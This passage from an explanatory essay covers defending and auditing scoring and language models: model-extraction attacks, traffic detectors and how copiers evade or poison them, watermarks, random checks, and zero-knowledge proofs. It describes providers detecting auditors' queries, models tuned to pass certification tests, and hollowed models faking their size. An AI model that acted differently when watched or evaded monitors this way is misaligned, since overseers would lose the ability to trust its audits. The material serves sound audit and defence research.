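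Noise also gives little protection to a simple formula. Suppose the fraud-scoring company adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds of every order, and a shop fits the earlier formula to 10,000 real orders. If order values typically vary by about $100, independently of the other features, the shop's estimate of the weight on each $100 will typically be off by 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The true weight is 0.4, so the copy is nearly perfect. The same noise would push an order with a 27% chance of fraud over the 50% threshold about one time in six. Giving repeated orders the same noise wouldn't help, because the shop averages across different orders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee covers only the recovery of one input's score.

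### Limiting queries

Query limits work best for models that take many answers to copy. Copying each of the small neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested took about 108,000 yes-or-no answers. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, that would take about three years with one account but only 11 days with 100 accounts. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, but they also delay honest new customers, and small businesses may find it harder to supply the documents.

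A shop with 5,000 orders a day also needs 5,000 scores a day. The company could require a payment reference with each order to stop the shop from scoring invented ones. But 10,000 real orders were enough to copy the noisy formula above, and this shop would have that many in two days.

### Watching for unusual traffic

Queries from a copier often look harmless one at a time. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compared whole batches of queries to language models. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with samples of older traffic that the company believes is honest, by calculating

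(average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old sample) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

If the new queries resemble the old ones, the three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero. If a copier keeps asking about one subject, the new queries might have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.45 to the old ones, while the old ones have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other. The result is then 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.2. The company sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so it needs no examples of copying.

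Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of copiers' queries with ordinary ones. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch that came entirely from a copier. It also caught 93.7% of batches in which copiers sent a tenth of the queries, and 59.0% of those in which they sent a twentieth.

The detector worked much better on large batches. In a smaller set of tests, where 5% of the queries in each batch came from a copier, it caught 1.2% of batches of 100 queries and 74.4% of batches of 1,500. Chance could easily produce five odd queries in 100, but it is much less likely to produce 75 in 1,500.

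Copiers can choose queries that look more ordinary. In one test, this cut detection at the lowest proportion from 84% to 70%, but also cut the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. A patient copier might do better by getting queries into the sample of supposedly honest traffic. When copiers' queries made up 5% of that sample, the detector raised false alarms for 63% of honest batches.

A real service would probably have a higher false alarm rate than the 0.3% measured in the tests. Much of the honest test traffic came from published collections of questions and reviews, and real customers are likely to differ more from one another and change over time.

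### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector flags mostly honest accounts if copying is rare. Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts are copying its model, and a detector catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 copiers and about 10,000 honest accounts, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.3%, it would still flag about 3,000 honest accounts.

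Monitoring each account over many queries helps. Suppose a detector flags 90% of copiers' query batches and 1% of honest accounts' batches, and its errors are independent. If the company acts only after three flagged batches in a row, it catches 73% of copiers (0.9³) and wrongly flags one in a million honest accounts (0.01³). With 100 copiers and about a million honest accounts, that gives 73 correct flags and about one wrong one.

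But errors often aren't independent, because an honest customer with an unusual business looks unusual on every check. If the company has 1,000 such customers, they could all fail all three checks and outnumber the copiers the company catches by about 14 to one. Reviewing 1,073 accounts would be easier than reviewing 10,000, but staff would still have to do it before closing any.

Spreading the queries over many accounts makes copying harder to detect. An account that sends 100 queries stands out if all of them are for copying, but is almost undetectable if only five are and the rest are ordinary. A copier who needs 150,000 answers could therefore use 30,000 accounts and send 3 million queries in all. That would be expensive for most copiers, but the resellers in the distillation campaigns already had real customers whose requests hid the copying.

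Combining everyone's traffic wouldn't solve this. Even if each of the 100 copiers sent ten times as many queries as an average account, together they would send only about 0.1% of the total, far below the 5% that the detector often missed. The company would have to group accounts that shared something, such as a payment card or an internet address, but careful copiers avoid sharing either.

### Proving that someone copied a model

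A watermark can help a model's owner prove that someone copied the model, though it can't prevent the copying. Mapmakers have used invented streets in the same way. The owner picks some secret inputs and makes the model give unusual answers to them. If a rival's model gives the same unusual answers, it probably learned them from the original. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs, and an independently built model has a 10% chance of matching each unusual answer. Its chance of matching 15 or more is about one in 100 billion.

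In a credit or fraud score, the unusual answers may give some real people wrong scores if the secret inputs resemble real applicants. If the inputs resemble nobody, a copier may never send anything like them, and then the copy won't contain the watermark. Even if the copier does send them, a copy that uses a simple formula may not keep the watermark, because a few weights can't reproduce 20 isolated exceptions.

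Owners can also put watermarks in the text that a language model writes. Wang and colleagues note that some of these watermarks survive distillation but that paraphrasing can remove them. They also point out that a watermark identifies a copy only after the copier has released it. If a rival uses its copy privately, the owner may never be able to test it.

### Inputs that people can't easily fake

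None of these measures would make it harder for a borrower who has read the lender's formula to game it. The lender has to make its inputs harder to fake, or rely on inputs that are already hard to fake. The strategy-robust formulas in the Kenyan experiment took the second approach, giving less weight to behaviours that people could change easily. A lender can also get information directly from someone with less reason to lie, such as an employer or a bank.

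A weak feature that the lender can verify may be more useful than a strong one that it can't. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay a loan and 500 would default. If everyone is honest, stated income sorts 90% of each group correctly, so the lender makes 100 mistakes. Rent records that come straight from landlords sort only 80% correctly, so the lender makes 200. But some of the 450 defaulters whom stated income would have ruled out may exaggerate it, adding to the lender's mistakes.

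| Share of the 450 who exaggerate | Mistakes using stated income | Mistakes using rent records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 |
| 22% | about 200 | 200 |
| 40% | 280 | 200 |
| All | 550 | 200 |

The rent records are the better choice once more than 100 of the 450 exaggerate.

Some of the best evidence for verifying information at its source comes from taxation. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority had randomly selected for a thorough audit. The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties such as employers, but substantial evasion on self-reported income.

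The source of the data can still lie. A landlord might report rent his cousin never paid, and the Colombian officials who could alter households' answers were themselves the source. Verification also disadvantages people without formal records, such as those who earn and pay rent in cash.

A lender can be misled even by accurate data. The borrower who took a one-week loan of $2,500 from a relative did have a low card balance on the reporting date, and her bank reported it correctly. If the lender used her average balance over 12 months instead, one low month would reduce her average card use only from 60% to about 56%. That would add 8 points to her hypothetical score of 570, leaving her well short of 640. However, a borrower who had paid off the same debt for good would need nine months to reach 640, and the lender would be refusing a safer customer until then.

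### Random checks

Checking everything is expensive, but checking a random sample can be enough to make lying a bad bet. Suppose a false income figure gets an applicant a loan that is worth $300 to him, while getting caught costs him $2,000. If the lender checks a fraction *q* of applications, lying doesn't pay once

2,000*q* > 300(1 − *q*)

which means checking more than 13% of them. At $50 a check, investigating one in seven of 1,000 applicants costs about $7,000, compared with $50,000 for all of them.

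The lender can publish its formula, the penalty and the proportion of applications it checks, and has to hide only which ones it will check. A random choice makes a good secret for the same reasons a cipher key does. If the lender checked only applications that looked suspicious, applicants could learn how to avoid being checked.

In the Danish study, the tax authority also sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning that it might audit them. Those taxpayers reported more of the income that no third party reports.

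Random checks don't deter someone who has nothing to lose. A thief using a false name won't pay the $2,000, so to stop him the lender has to check before it hands over the money. The checks also take up honest applicants' time.

### Retraining

A company can retrain its model when people learn to game a feature, but it needs evidence first. If borrowers start gaming a formula in January and bad loans typically take a year to default, the lender won't see much of the damage until the following January. Suppose gaming lets through 50 extra bad loans a month that lose $400 each, and the lender needs three more months to build and test a new formula. In those 15 months it will make 750 of these loans, which will cost it $300,000. Companies can retrain fraud models sooner, because cardholders usually complain within weeks.

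Retraining can also fail to stabilize, as it did in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation. And a shop gets no evidence about the orders it blocks unless it accepts a small random share of them. If it would otherwise block 5,000 orders a month and accepts 1% of them, it will learn what happened to 50, at the cost of whatever fraud they contain.

### Letting an auditor see the model

A company can let an outsider check its model without publishing it. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can recalculate scores, compare groups of applicants and look for features that should not be in the model. She needs the data and a working program as well as a description of the formula. Even privileged access may not be enough, as the teachers' expert in Houston found.

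Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, doubt that such arrangements are often practical. Audits are expensive and need rare expertise, the auditor has to protect the company's secrets, and the two sides may not find anyone they both trust.

If an auditor can only send queries, the company can change its answers when it recognises her. Suppose she sends 1,000 applications, half from each of two groups, and the model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. If the rules allow a gap of at most five percentage points, the company should fail. But each answer it changes can narrow the gap by 0.2 points, so it can pass by changing 25 answers, or 2.5% of the total.

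*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes including hidden test queries that the company can't distinguish from the others. If the company changed 25 of 1,000 answers, and the auditor already knew the model's true answers to 100 of the queries, perhaps from past applicants, the auditor would fail to catch any of the changes only about 7% of the time.

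### Proving a score without revealing the formula

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that companies prove they have applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule stays secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its formula. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later pass off a different formula as the one it committed to. With each score, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula and the applicant's data produce that score, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

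In simplified form, the company turns its calculation into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. Suppose a false claim produces two different polynomials of degree one million, and the checker compares them at a point chosen at random from about 10⁷⁶ possibilities. The chance that they match there is at most one in 10⁷⁰, so one comparison will almost certainly expose the false claim. Extra random values keep the comparison from revealing the weights.

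Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, measured the computing resources required for two small models on an Apple workstation. *zkComposer* (2026) gives a figure for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a much larger machine.

| Model | Time to calculate the result | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 110 parameters | 4.7 microseconds | 0.61 seconds |
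| Neural network for credit risk, 7,800 parameters | 6.7 microseconds | 0.74 seconds |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens of text | 0.095 seconds | 148 seconds |

Proving the credit model's result takes about 110,000 times as long as calculating it, but a lender with 10,000 applications a day could still prove every score in about two hours on one such computer. An applicant's software could check a proof in about 0.15 seconds. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a small credit model's scores unproven.

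Proving time is still a serious obstacle for large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes more than 13 minutes to prove. It also lists a developer's claim to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That would be far faster, but the claim comes from a company blog post without peer review. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

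Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A special processor can certify which program it is running, and in the studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, models took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long to run this way. But everyone then has to trust the processor's maker.

Companies can also prove how they trained a model. With ZkAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on them, such as a test for copyrighted material, and get the answer with a proof that it is correct. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. However, ZkAudit reveals the model's design, which makes the model easier to copy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, which can prove that a company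 trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the data secret.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a formula produced a score doesn't show that the formula is good. With such proofs, the Houston teachers could have confirmed that SAS's program produced their scores from the data it used, but not that the scores measured good teaching. A mistake in a pupil's test results would also have made a score wrong while leaving its proof valid.

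Proofs about accuracy or fairness on test data can mislead too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company sees an auditor's test cases before committing to a model, it can construct training data that makes the model do well on those cases and badly on others. In one experiment, a model qualified for a certificate of over 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new cases of the same kind. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable.

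These attacks worked because the company saw the test first, not because the cryptography failed. The company can't prepare for the test cases if it has to commit to its model before the auditor draws new ones, and the auditor doesn't reuse them. The method in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) instead checks fairness on a sample of customers' real queries, and a company's chance of cheating undetected falls exponentially as the sample grows.

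A company can also exaggerate what its model does. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed how to place a small language model inside the declared structure of a large one and fill the rest with weights that do almost nothing. The proofs are valid, although the company does only as much computation as a small model needs. Similarly, a lender could advertise a score with 300 features and give 297 of them a weight of zero.

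Finally, a one-off audit doesn't show which model the company uses the next day. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and behaved differently on the road. A lender could prove that every score came from the audited model, or use secure hardware to show which program is running. If it makes too many decisions to prove them all, it could record each one in a log that it can't secretly alter and prove a random sample. Someone else would have to choose the sample after the lender had made its decisions, so that the lender couldn't prepare only those cases.
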